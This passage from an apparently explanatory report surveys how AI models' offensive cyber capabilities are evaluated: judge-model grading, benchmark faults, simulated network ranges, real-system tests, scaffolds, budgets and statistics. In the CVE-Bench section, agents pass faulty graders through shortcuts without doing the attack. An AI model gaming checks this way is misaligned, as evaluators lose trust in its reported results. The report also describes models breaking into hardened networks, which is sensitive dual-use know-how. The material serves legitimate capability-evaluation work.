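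A good judge model can fail if the summaries it reads leave out the evidence, so an evaluator has to test the whole grading process against human labels. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one model summarise each attempt and another decide which checkpoints the agent had reached. They compared the results with human labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Human raters averaged 0.78 with each other, and the best pair of models reached 0.72 with the humans. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.71 when it judged summaries written by Gemini 3 Flash, but −0.33, which is worse than chance, when it judged its own summaries.

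Expert review is still the standard for checking the other two, but it is slow. Al-Kaswan and colleagues report that their raters often needed several hours per attempt at first, and somewhat less than an hour once they knew the challenges. At an hour each, reviewing the 575 captures in ExploitGym would take 575 hours.

One sensible design uses a program to check whether the attack worked and two different models to judge whether it took the intended route. Experts can then settle cases where the models disagree. They should also read a random sample of the cases where the models agree, since both models can make the same mistake.

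### Faults in tasks and graders

Like CyberGym, CVE-Bench has faults. Zhu and colleagues, some of whom also built CVE-Bench, describe two in its grading. One grader was meant to detect a type of database attack by looking for a delay command in the database's log. But the command could appear in the log without running, so agents could pass by including it anywhere in a request. This fault overstated agents' performance by 32.5 percentage points.

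The other grader gave credit when the web application contacted a forbidden server, but agents could contact the server directly without attacking the application. The researchers became suspicious because agents passed this test so consistently, and closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. They present both repairs as improvements made during the benchmark's development, so it would be a mistake to simply subtract these amounts from published CVE-Bench scores.

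Faults are common in benchmarks on other subjects too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of them, such as missing instructions or a grader that would reject correct answers. Experts reviewed 56 of these findings and fully confirmed 73%, while 91% were at least partly right. If the 73% held for all the agent's findings, about 19% of the tasks would have a major fault, not counting any that the agent missed. The study doesn't give a separate figure for cybersecurity. An audit like this is a good way to find tasks that need a closer look, but it isn't reliable enough to remove tasks on its own.

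Some of ExploitGym's tasks may be impossible. Many flaws can crash a program without ever giving an attacker control, and the researchers don't have a working exploit for every task. Across all their experiments, including some longer runs, the models exploited the intended flaw in 239 tasks. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of the full benchmark but 66% of those 239. Its success rate on the possible tasks lies between the two, so an ExploitGym score is easier to interpret as a comparison between models than as a percentage.

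### Shared tools for building tasks

Much of the code around a task has nothing to do with security. It starts the containers, connects the model, saves the record and runs the grader. The AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber* describes an open-source package that standardizes this work. It builds on Inspect, the institute's general tool for testing models. The developer writes one configuration file for the evaluation and another for the machines it needs.

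For the thumbnail service, one file would hold the agent's instructions and the other would describe the web server. The developer could then create a second version that withholds the source code from the agent, without rebuilding the server. AISI says it has used the package for everything from basic CTF tasks to simulated company networks. A shared format also helps other teams run the task and find mistakes.

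Inspect Cyber encourages developers to verify that each task has a solution, but it can't check whether the grader measures the right thing. Developers still have to test that themselves.

### Checking a task before use

A task is ready when it passes the following checks:

1. Run a reference solution through the real grader several times. It should pass every time on the vulnerable target and fail on the patched one. If nobody has a working solution, report the task separately from those with a proven solution.

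2. Repeat this for every version of the task. A solution that works with the defences off may be impossible with them on. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under strict security policies, replays each reference solution under the strictest policy and tries to write a new one if the original fails.

3. Run an agent that does nothing, and another that submits random text. Neither should pass. In the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service test, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, against 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

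4. Ask an expert who didn't write the task to solve it with only the information and tools that the agent will have. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues point out that experts often leave out details they take for granted. The author is therefore the person least likely to notice that the instructions are incomplete.

5. Try the task on several models and read the surprising results. If every agent fails an easy task, it may be impossible. If weak agents pass a hard one, there may be a shortcut.

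6. Read the failures in which the agent seems to have reached the goal, because the grader may be too strict. *Permission Denied* allows a repair only if it makes the grader accept more correct outcomes. The researchers then use the repaired grader for every version of the task, and keep the original results so that others can see what changed.

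## Testing on simulated networks and real systems

Most of the tasks described so far end once the agent has exploited a single program. A real intruder also has to decide which of many machines to attack, work out where a stolen password is useful, notice when a tool has failed, and abandon a plan that isn't working.

An agent that is good at single steps can still be bad at long attacks. If an agent gets each step of a 32-step attack right 95% of the time and cannot retry, it will complete the whole attack in only about 19% of attempts (0.95³²). Real agents can retry, so their success depends heavily on whether they notice and recover from mistakes, which short puzzles barely test.

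Two OpenAI models scored higher on Irregular's short tasks than on its multi-stage scenarios. On the Atomic Challenges, which are short, well-defined tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It averaged 27% on CyScenarioBench, where the agent has to plan a multi-stage operation, adapt it and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in both of those Atomic categories and 59% on CyScenarioBench, so the short tasks left little room to measure its improvement over Sol. The steps within the scenarios may also be harder than the Atomic tasks, so the gap between the two benchmarks may not reflect planning alone.

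CyScenarioBench has ten scenarios, and Irregular reports that Astra solved nine of them at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. If the scenarios count equally, 10 of the 41 points Astra lost came from the scenario it never solved, and the other 31 came from scenarios it solved in some attempts but not all.

### Why AISI began building ranges

AISI adapted public CTF challenges before building its own ranges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the CTF challenges were unrealistic and too simple, and rarely represented the monitoring that defenders use to spot an intruder. AISI wanted networks with several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive tools.

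The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step corporate intrusion, would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The simulation's designers built a route to the goal into the network, so they know the steps in advance and can count how many an agent completes. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, models an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

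| Date (2026) | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts, average of 22 steps | Not completed |
| Around the start of May | GPT-5.5 | Completed in 2 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mid-May | Claude Mythos | Reportedly completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Reportedly completed |

The last row is the least certain. It comes from Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a second-hand brief that uses the word "reportedly". Even if the figures are right, a rise from three successes in ten to six in ten could be due to chance.

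Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts. Three runs completed all 32, so the other seven averaged about 18, a little over half. Completing 22 steps also doesn't mean that an agent has done 69% of the work, because some steps take much longer than others. An evaluator should report the number of complete runs alongside the average, and preferably also where the failed runs stopped.

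Comparing results from the range with those from AISI's suite of 95 narrow tasks shows what the range adds. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Their order was reversed on The Last Ones, but both differences are too small to mean much. GPT-5.4's result is more informative because it passed 52.4% of the expert-level tasks but had not completed the range, which only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had done at that point. The narrow scores alone would have shown that GPT-5.4 was weaker, but not that it had yet to complete a whole attack.

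### Zero Energy

On both of these ranges, an agent has to find a route that someone else has already worked out. AISI built Zero Energy to test whether a model could discover a route of its own. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes a company network that its designers had checked against likely threats and put through a security design review, in which the NCSC took part. The review found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary for this.

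The fictional company does commercially sensitive research. Its network has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate systems, management, and research and development. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Each forest is controlled separately, so an administrator in one doesn't automatically have power in the others. The company's administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated workstation, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. The machines also run endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each computer.

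The agent had to recover the research forest's administrator password. AISI gave it no internet access and no hints about how to reach the password.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would change little.

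GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Several headlines refer to this run when they say the model broke in within five hours. The median run took almost three times as long. The median is the better figure for comparing models, though the fastest run shows defenders how little time they might have to react.

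According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses about the network's hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different machines. They also built or repaired their own tools. This work drew on cryptography, operating system internals and network protocol analysis. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

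AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The first models to solve it succeeded on every attempt, so evaluators can now learn little from it about any model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, except how quickly and cheaply the model can finish. A range with more intermediate goals might have stayed useful for longer. But designers can't list the steps of a route they don't know exists, so a range with no planted route is harder to score in stages than The Last Ones.

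Such a range is also harder to check before use, because without a known route nobody can run a reference solution. Commercial ranges usually avoid this problem. For example, SpecterOps, which helped build Zero Energy, advertises ranges with "known completion paths". Customers then know that the task is possible and can count an agent's steps, but they learn less about whether the agent can find an unintended route.

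Comparisons between Zero Energy and the earlier ranges require caution. AISI's report covers only three OpenAI models, so it doesn't directly support Infosecurity Magazine's claim that the results reveal the two Astra models to be far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. The claim may well be true. Mythos Preview's results come from The Last Ones, an easier range on which it often failed, so it would probably have struggled with Zero Energy, but the report doesn't include that test.

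### How Zero Energy differs from a real company

AISI's report lists many differences between Zero Energy and a real company's network. Some of them probably made the attack harder, so not all of them are reasons to discount the result. The effects in the table are judgements rather than measurements.

| Difference | Likely effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| The misconfigured router let the models reach internal services from the start | Easier |
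| No security team watched the network or responded to alerts | Easier |
| Some Windows protections were off, including Credential Guard | Easier |
| The machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards | Easier than a promptly patched network, but not unusual |
| The network had no old, neglected systems | Harder |
| The company had no real users to trick or to make mistakes | Harder |
| The network was small and used no cloud services | Unclear |

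Credential Guard keeps login secrets in a part of memory that even an attacker with control of Windows has trouble reading. AISI turned off this protection and related ones because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. This is a common problem with simulated networks, because virtualisation can interfere with defences. Attackers often use stolen credentials to move between machines, so the missing protection could have affected the results considerably. An evaluator could estimate the effect by running a few attempts on physical machines with Credential Guard on.

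The missing patches make "no known attack path" a weaker claim than it sounds. Diario TI reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so the machines lacked at least two months of fixes. A network with no known route from start to finish can still contain publicly known flaws, so the models may have combined some of these with the techniques they devised themselves.

AISI plans to fix the router in the next version. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the new version will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Adding the two positions is better than fixing the router alone, because if a model succeeds from the inside but not from the outside, AISI will know that the obstacle is getting into the network.

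AISI's researchers thought the results supported the conclusion that both Astra models met OpenAI's Critical threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). Zero Energy fits the "novel" and "broad goal" parts of the threshold's condition about whole attacks well, because the models had only a goal and worked out for themselves how to reach it. It fits the "hardened" part less well because of the router and the missing Windows protections. Still, the models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, which leaves little doubt that they can reliably attack a network with this level of defence.

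None of these tests, including AISI's, measured how much a model would help a human attacker. AISI regards its results as a minimum, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or some human guidance might improve them.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded the same day in the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He warned about what the test doesn't prove, but still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help.

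That conclusion depends on how Zero Energy compares with ordinary networks, which the test didn't measure. Haigh based it on the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees, and he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. This is plausible, because many companies have servers that nobody has patched for years, while Zero Energy had none. But Haigh didn't say what share of real networks is vulnerable, and outsiders can't check.

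He also advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and predicted that open-weight models would match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. The prediction relies on the lag AISI has measured between open-weight and closed models. That lag may be longer for the hardest tasks, since open-weight models solved very few of those in SEC-bench Pro.

According to Diario TI, Haigh said that attacks like these would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. With a median run of 15.4 hours, an attentive team would have a chance to isolate the affected machines, but a company that reads its security alerts once a day might not find out until the attack was over.

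### Adding defenders

After testing Mythos Preview in April, AISI said its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and did not penalize agents for actions that would set off an alert. It planned to simulate hardened networks with endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy is hardened and has automated endpoint protection, but nobody responds to incidents, so an agent that sets off an alert can usually continue.

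This gap matters because avoiding detection may be a weak point for current models. In Irregular's Atomic Challenges, Astra averaged 52% on evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%, although Astra did better in every other category. If evasion has improved so little, tests on a range without defenders will overstate how much more dangerous Astra is than Sol in a well-monitored company. The evidence is limited, however, because the whole Atomic suite has only 22 challenges and short evasion tasks may not resemble staying hidden for 15 hours.

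Some companies have already put defenders into ranges. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes tests in which an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration, and in several military-style networks no attack succeeded. The company promotes automated defence, so these figures need independent confirmation. The wide spread still suggests that the defender and the network strongly affect the result, so a success rate against defenders would mean little unless the evaluator also described the defenders.

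Human defenders would be more realistic, but they make a test harder to repeat because they get tired and learn from earlier attacks. If the same security team faces Sol on Monday and Astra on Tuesday, what the team learned on Monday makes the test harder for Astra. An automated defender behaves more consistently, and an evaluator can reset it between runs, but an agent might find a weakness in it that no human team would have.

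A reasonable compromise is to run most attempts against an automated defender, then a few against human defenders who have never seen the range. The evaluator could also record every alert the attack would have set off and ask experienced analysts when they would have noticed the attack. This costs much less than a live exercise, and AISI could do it with an existing range if it has kept the logs.

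### FrontierCyber

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a private test that uses real systems instead of the imitations in ranges and gives the agent no guidance on where to look. The targets include physical phones, routers, hosted services, and widely used software such as the PostgreSQL database and the FFmpeg video tools.

Searching real software for unknown flaws isn't a benchmark on its own. One team may find a flaw because it chose an easy target or happened to look in the right file, and once the maintainers know about the flaw, nobody can repeat the discovery under the same conditions. FrontierCyber makes searches comparable by giving every model the same starting position, tools, budget and objective, and letting each model choose how to reach it.

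In one challenge, the agent controls an app with no special permissions on a phone and has to steal a file from the Downloads folder. Models have worked much as a human researcher would, listing the system components that could give them access, picking a few candidates, and reverse-engineering those to look for a flaw. In a harder challenge, the agent can only send the phone a text message. One model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant.

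As in a CTF task, the agent proves it succeeded by recovering a hidden flag. Irregular also places markers that reveal partial progress. For example, testers install an app with an unusual name on a phone. A web page shouldn't be able to find out which other apps are on the phone, so if that name turns up in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the final goal. Experts review such cases with help from a model that Irregular calibrates against the experts' grades.

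When a range has no planted route, evaluators can't list the steps in advance, but this approach lets them put markers in places that an agent shouldn't be able to reach. A future version of Zero Energy could do the same with a different marker in each forest.

Tests on real systems sometimes leave out some of the systems' defences. Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but the challenge had the browser's content sandbox turned off. A real attacker would normally have needed a second flaw to escape that sandbox. Astra's attack on a widely used open-source database was closer to real conditions. It worked on the latest release available at the time, and an attacker who could reach a vulnerable server over the network could have run commands on it. Astra also found a flaw that let a phone app change or delete text messages when it had permission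 only to read them. Irregular is reporting all these flaws to the organisations responsible for the software.

Real systems keep changing, so Irregular compares models only on a dated snapshot. Challenges on the same snapshot can still become easier over time. If a flaw becomes public in July, a challenge that required discovering it in June may require only a web search or recall from training data in September. Irregular therefore also requires that the models run at the same time, and says testers should publish the date with the results. In its article on Astra, Irregular says that Sol and Astra ran on the same snapshot but doesn't give the dates of the runs. If Sol ran much earlier, part of Astra's lead could come from tasks that had become easier.

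### Predicting how hard a task is

The designer of a planted flaw can judge its difficulty fairly easily, because they know what an agent has to find. In a FrontierCyber challenge, nobody knows in advance what the solution is or whether one exists. Irregular therefore predicts a difficulty score for each challenge before any model attempts it, and sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands.

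The score depends on features of the target and the task, including the programming language, how readable and exposed the code is, how closely researchers have examined it, and how often people have found flaws in it. Irregular also considers what access the agent starts with, how many flaws it will probably have to combine, and how strong the defences are.

For phones and other devices, the scorer starts with the score for the most similar software that the method can already handle. For example, an attack through a web link starts from the score for a browser. The scorer then multiplies that score by separate factors for the entry point, the objective and the device's settings. After the runs, Irregular compares its predictions with what the models did.

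Its published results for Sol and Astra allow a rough check of the bands.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

If the predictions were good, success would fall from each band to the next. Astra's success falls from Easy to Medium but rises again on Hard. Sol's is almost the same across the first three bands, and slightly higher on Hard than on Easy. Elite is the only band where success falls as predicted for both models.

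### Why the bands don't order success

Chance could explain part of this. Irregular doesn't publish the number of challenges in each band, but if the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals imply between about 15 and 60 Easy challenges, at most about 26 Elite ones, and between about 160 and 200 Medium and Hard ones combined. With that many challenges, a nine-point gap between Medium and Hard would arise by chance about one time in five even if the two bands were equally difficult for Astra, and more often if one band is much smaller than the other.

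So the results don't show that Hard challenges are easier than Medium ones, but they make it unlikely that Medium challenges are much easier than Hard ones, unless one of the two bands is very small. Sol's 14% on Easy challenges amounts to only about two to eight successes, too few to say much about that band.

As in ExploitGym, some challenges may be impossible. A little-studied program that looks like an easy target can have no serious flaw, while a famous database can have one that everyone has missed. Impossible challenges could well have lowered Astra's score on Medium challenges, but they can't explain Sol's low score on Easy ones, because Astra solved 63% of those.

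The difficulty predictions may also be more accurate for people than for models. Unreadable code slows human researchers down, and they may never get round to examining an obscure component. A model can read a lot of code that a person would find tedious, but may struggle with a simple task that requires tracking a device's state for hours. If this is the cause, models from other developers should show a similar pattern.

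The successes may also not be independent. Irregular builds its suite by pairing different systems with different objectives, so several challenges may share the same software. An agent that finds one flaw in a database might use it to read a file in one challenge and run commands in another. Two or three such discoveries in the Hard band could raise Astra's score there by several points. Chance would then be a more plausible explanation than the number of challenges suggests.

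Finally, the bands may mix different kinds of task. Some FrontierCyber challenges use old versions of software with known flaws, so the agent only has to build the exploit. Irregular labels these challenges but doesn't report Astra's results on them separately. A Hard band with many known flaws could be easier for a model than a Medium band that requires finding new ones, particularly if the model has memorized the known flaws from its training data.

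Overlapping challenges and chance are probably enough to explain why Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Sol's flat results are more puzzling, and the published figures don't explain them. Irregular could narrow the possible explanations by publishing the number of challenges in each band, the number of distinct flaws behind the 86 successes, and separate results for known and unknown flaws. It has promised a more detailed report on the suite and its scoring.

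Until then, the total number of challenges solved is more reliable than the results by difficulty band. Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, and that comparison holds however Irregular sorts them, provided that the runs took place at about the same time. Irregular also proposes to judge a model's capability by the highest difficulty it can reach. The current bands don't support that, because solving a Hard challenge isn't clearly more impressive than solving a Medium one. The zero on Elite challenges is also hard to interpret, because there may be only a handful of them and some may have no solution.

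### How far to trust Irregular's results

Irregular builds evaluations for AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in how people see these tests. *FrontierCyber* begins by arguing that models are saturating established benchmarks, which gives developers a reason to buy new ones. The evidence from Cybench and CyberGym supports that argument, so the conflict of interest matters less there than for the difficulty bands, which no outsider has checked.

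Irregular's ties to OpenAI are another reason for caution, and its article on Astra praises the company's commitment to testing. But the article also reports the lack of progress on evasion and gives the percentages that show the problem with Irregular's own bands.

Tests outside the laboratory are still needed even when a benchmark uses real software. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article about using frontier models in cyber defence, warns that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. FrontierCyber is closer to reality than a simulated company because its phones and databases are products that people use. But the phones sit in a rack with no owner to notice anything wrong, and Irregular says it could later add the need to avoid alerts and monitoring.

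## Setting budgets, scaffolds and the number of attempts

A score describes a model together with its scaffold, its budget and the number of attempts it had. Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a model. Turtayev and colleagues showed its importance on InterCode-CTF in 2024. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) notes that prompting, tool use and multiple attempts could change the results substantially. GPT-5.5's results on ExploitBench are a more recent example.

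### GPT-5.5 in four setups

Lee and Brumley base their main results on the same plain scaffold for every model. It gives the agent six tools and 300 turns, and does not manage long conversations. They also ran GPT-5.5 with the same turn limit in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which adds its own instructions and manages what stays in the model's context window.

Both scaffolds can also automatically remind the agent to submit something if it has gone 50 turns without submitting, warn it when it has used 75% of its turns, and ask it to continue if it stops early.

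| GPT-5.5's setup | Gained control inside the sandbox or beyond | Gained control outside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average share of the 16 capabilities | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold | 13 | 2 | 0 | 29% | $51 |
| Plain scaffold with reminders | 22 | 1 | 0 | 34% | $67 |
| Codex | 20 | 1 | 1 | 33% | $10 |
| Codex with reminders | 32 | 10 | 2 | 41% | – |

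The first three columns give the number of flaws, out of 41, based on the best attempt at each. The percentages are averages over all attempts. They and most of the figures in the last row come from a June 2026 copy of Lee and Brumley's leaderboard.

Codex with reminders got GPT-5.5 out of the sandbox on ten flaws instead of two, and neither change had this effect alone. In their May paper, which doesn't include that row, Lee and Brumley called the benefit of Codex "real but small", which was fair for Codex alone. Codex tends to stop before it has used all its turns, so the reminders may have helped more in Codex. The difference between models was still larger, since Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68% in the plain scaffold without reminders.

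Reminders don't help every model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received them, the number of flaws it exploited to gain control inside the sandbox fell from 16 to 8. Lee and Brumley treat this as a sign that models respond differently to coaching. But connection failures that ended Gemini's attempts early also roughly tripled, and they probably caused part of the fall.

A uniform scaffold is better for comparing models, because differences in score are then easier to attribute to the models. To estimate what an attacker could do, the evaluator should use the best scaffold available for each model, since an attacker would too. Publishing both scores shows how much a model's performance depends on the scaffold.

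### Limits on turns, time, tokens and money

ExploitBench limits turns, ExploitGym limits time, and Kassianik and colleagues limit spending. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of narrow tasks with a token limit. Each kind of limit favours some models for reasons unrelated to their hacking skill.

| Limit | Example | What distorts the comparison |
|---|---|---|
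| Turns | 300 in ExploitBench | Some models do more in each turn |
| Time | Two hours in ExploitGym | Some providers' servers are slower |
| Tokens | 2.5 million in AISI's narrow suite | Some models use many cheap tokens and others use few expensive ones |
| Money | Usually $2.10 per attempt in *Beyond Success Rate* | Prices and discounts vary and change |

Lee and Brumley limit the number of turns because results under time or money limits depend on the provider's server speed and prices as well as the model's skill. They note that under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, the number of turns differed about eightfold between models. In their own tests, when Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, it reached the faulty code in under three minutes on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took almost four hours. Gemini needed 84 times as long but used only 4.5 times as many turns (144 against 32).

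However, the amount of text a model produces per turn varies about threefold by their own figures, so a turn isn't quite the "same unit of effort for every model" that they claim it is. A model that writes a long script and tests several ideas at once will get further in 300 turns than one that tests them one at a time.

A turn limit can also hold back a strong model. Lee and Brumley argue that their 300-turn limit wasn't the main obstacle for the publicly available models they tested, because failed attempts didn't cluster there. But on OpenAI's internal version of the benchmark, the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored about twice as high when it hit fewer limits.

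A tight limit on tokens may stop a different model first than a tight limit on spending. Vals AI reports that on its private CyberBench, a model called Wonder used more tokens per test than Gemini 4 Argon (an average of 12.5 million, compared with 8.3 million) but cost less ($3.66, compared with $5.11).

Money matters most to a company choosing a model, but it is the hardest of the four to hold constant. Lee and Brumley halved their costs by connecting directly to each provider instead of going through an intermediary. The provider could then reuse its work on earlier parts of the conversation, for which it charges less. The scores didn't change, but under a spending limit the agents could have done about twice as much work for the same money.

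The evaluator should choose the limit that fits the question and record the other three. A time limit suits the question of whether an agent can exploit a flaw before most users install the patch. If almost no attempts reach the limit, the choice makes little difference.

### Why AISI uses two budgets

AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task on its narrow suite, but up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. It uses the narrow suite to compare models over time, so it gives every model the same token limit and the same simple scaffold. AISI also says that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate.

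Even 2.5 million tokens is now enough for most of the suite. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

The ranges are meant to show how far a model can get in a long attack, so they need a large token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit on the narrow suite. Even 100 million tokens may be too few, since AISI thinks performance on its ranges would probably keep improving beyond that.

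Recent models benefit most from larger token budgets, so a low limit understates their capabilities more than those of older models. A comparison at 2.5 million tokens gives every model the same limit, but it can make the newest models' lead look smaller than it would be for an attacker with a larger budget.

### When one success is enough

Evaluators use pass@k for the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task will succeed. To estimate it, they run *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the successes, *c*:

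pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

For example, suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and the evaluator wants to estimate its chance of succeeding at least once in five. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them include only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, compared with 30% for a single attempt.

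On a benchmark with many tasks, the evaluator has to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. Applying the formula to the pooled results overstates pass@k if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

Pass@k is the right measure for an attacker who can retry with little effort or expense, go unnoticed, and tell which attempt worked. Someone building an exploit against their own copy of a browser meets all three conditions, so they can discard 99 failed attempts and use the one that works.

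Reliability matters more when a failure has consequences. On a live network, a failed attempt might set off an alert or crash a server. It also matters for defensive work such as patching, because if an agent writes five patches and only one is correct, someone still has to find out which one.

To measure reliability, an evaluator can estimate the probability that all *k* attempts succeed as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where *c* is the number of successes in *n* recorded attempts. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the estimated chance that three attempts all succeed is 1 in 120, while the chance that at least one does is 71%.

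Cheng and colleagues point out that attackers may get only one chance to use an exploit, so its stability is often critical. But an agent could fail many times in private before producing a stable exploit. Evaluators should therefore measure how often the agent succeeds in producing an exploit separately from how often the finished exploit works.

The number of attempts also affects headline results. Mythos Preview had full successes on 18 ExploitBench flaws, counting any flaw on which at least one of three attempts worked. For the median flaw among those 18, two of the three attempts worked. Cheng and colleagues also report 21 flaws by combining the attempts with and without reminders. That figure is the best of six attempts across two setups, so it isn't comparable with another model's best of three.

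### What ten runs can show

With only ten or so runs, a success rate is very uncertain. The Wilson interval is a common way to express this, and it still works when every run succeeds. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96, the 95% interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Model and range | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
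| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

AISI confirms the figure of 6 in 10 and says it came from a newer version of the same model. These runs are weak evidence that the newer version is better, because a difference at least this large could occur about a quarter of the time if the two versions were equally good.

The evidence of improvement is stronger on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved until the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Even so, a model that fails ten times in a row could have a true success rate as high as 28%.

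An evaluator would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 42 runs of one model would cost about $7,000. That is probably much less than the cost of spending five months building the range, so evaluators who can afford to build one should usually run it more than ten times.

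The results of 12 successes in 12 attempts and 3 in 10 come from different ranges, so their intervals can't be used to compare the two models. If the range were the same, 12 in 12 would be clearly better. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 in 12 and GPT-6 Astra's 11 in 11 come from the same range, but they are too similar to show which model is more reliable.

The intervals also apply only to the network tested. The 76–100% interval means that GPT-6.2 Astra would probably succeed in most further runs on Zero Energy under the same conditions, not that it could break into at least 76% of well-defended networks. AISI has only one network from which to estimate that share, and further runs on it wouldn't enlarge the sample.

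Another network might lack the one weakness that every successful run relied on. On its narrow suite, AISI accounts for differences between tasks by repeatedly resampling both tasks and runs and checking how much the result changes. Learning much about networks in general with the same method would require many ranges.

### Counting the cost

In July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues compared what models could do for a given amount of money. They used the same simple scaffold for an offensive test and a defensive one, and didn't tell the agents about the spending limit. The offensive test was a hard version of 39 Cybench tasks, with three attempts at each.

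| Model | Spending limit | Success rate | Refusals | Published cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | None | $1.45 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | None | $1.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.42 |

The last column appears to be about three times the cost of a successful attempt, because it divides the cost of all three rounds by the average number of tasks solved in one round. In another row of the study's results, DeepSeek v4 Pro had a limit of $0.75 per attempt and a total cost of $64.58. If that total covered only one attempt at each of its 38 tasks, the average would be $1.70 per attempt, which is above the limit, so the total must cover all three rounds. GPT-5.5's cost per successful attempt was therefore about $0.39, and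 the order of the models doesn't change.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solve because refused attempts cost little. It refused in 106 of its 117 attempts and solved the other 11, so its 9.4% solve rate barely measures its skill. GPT-5.5's few failures were apparently all refusals too.

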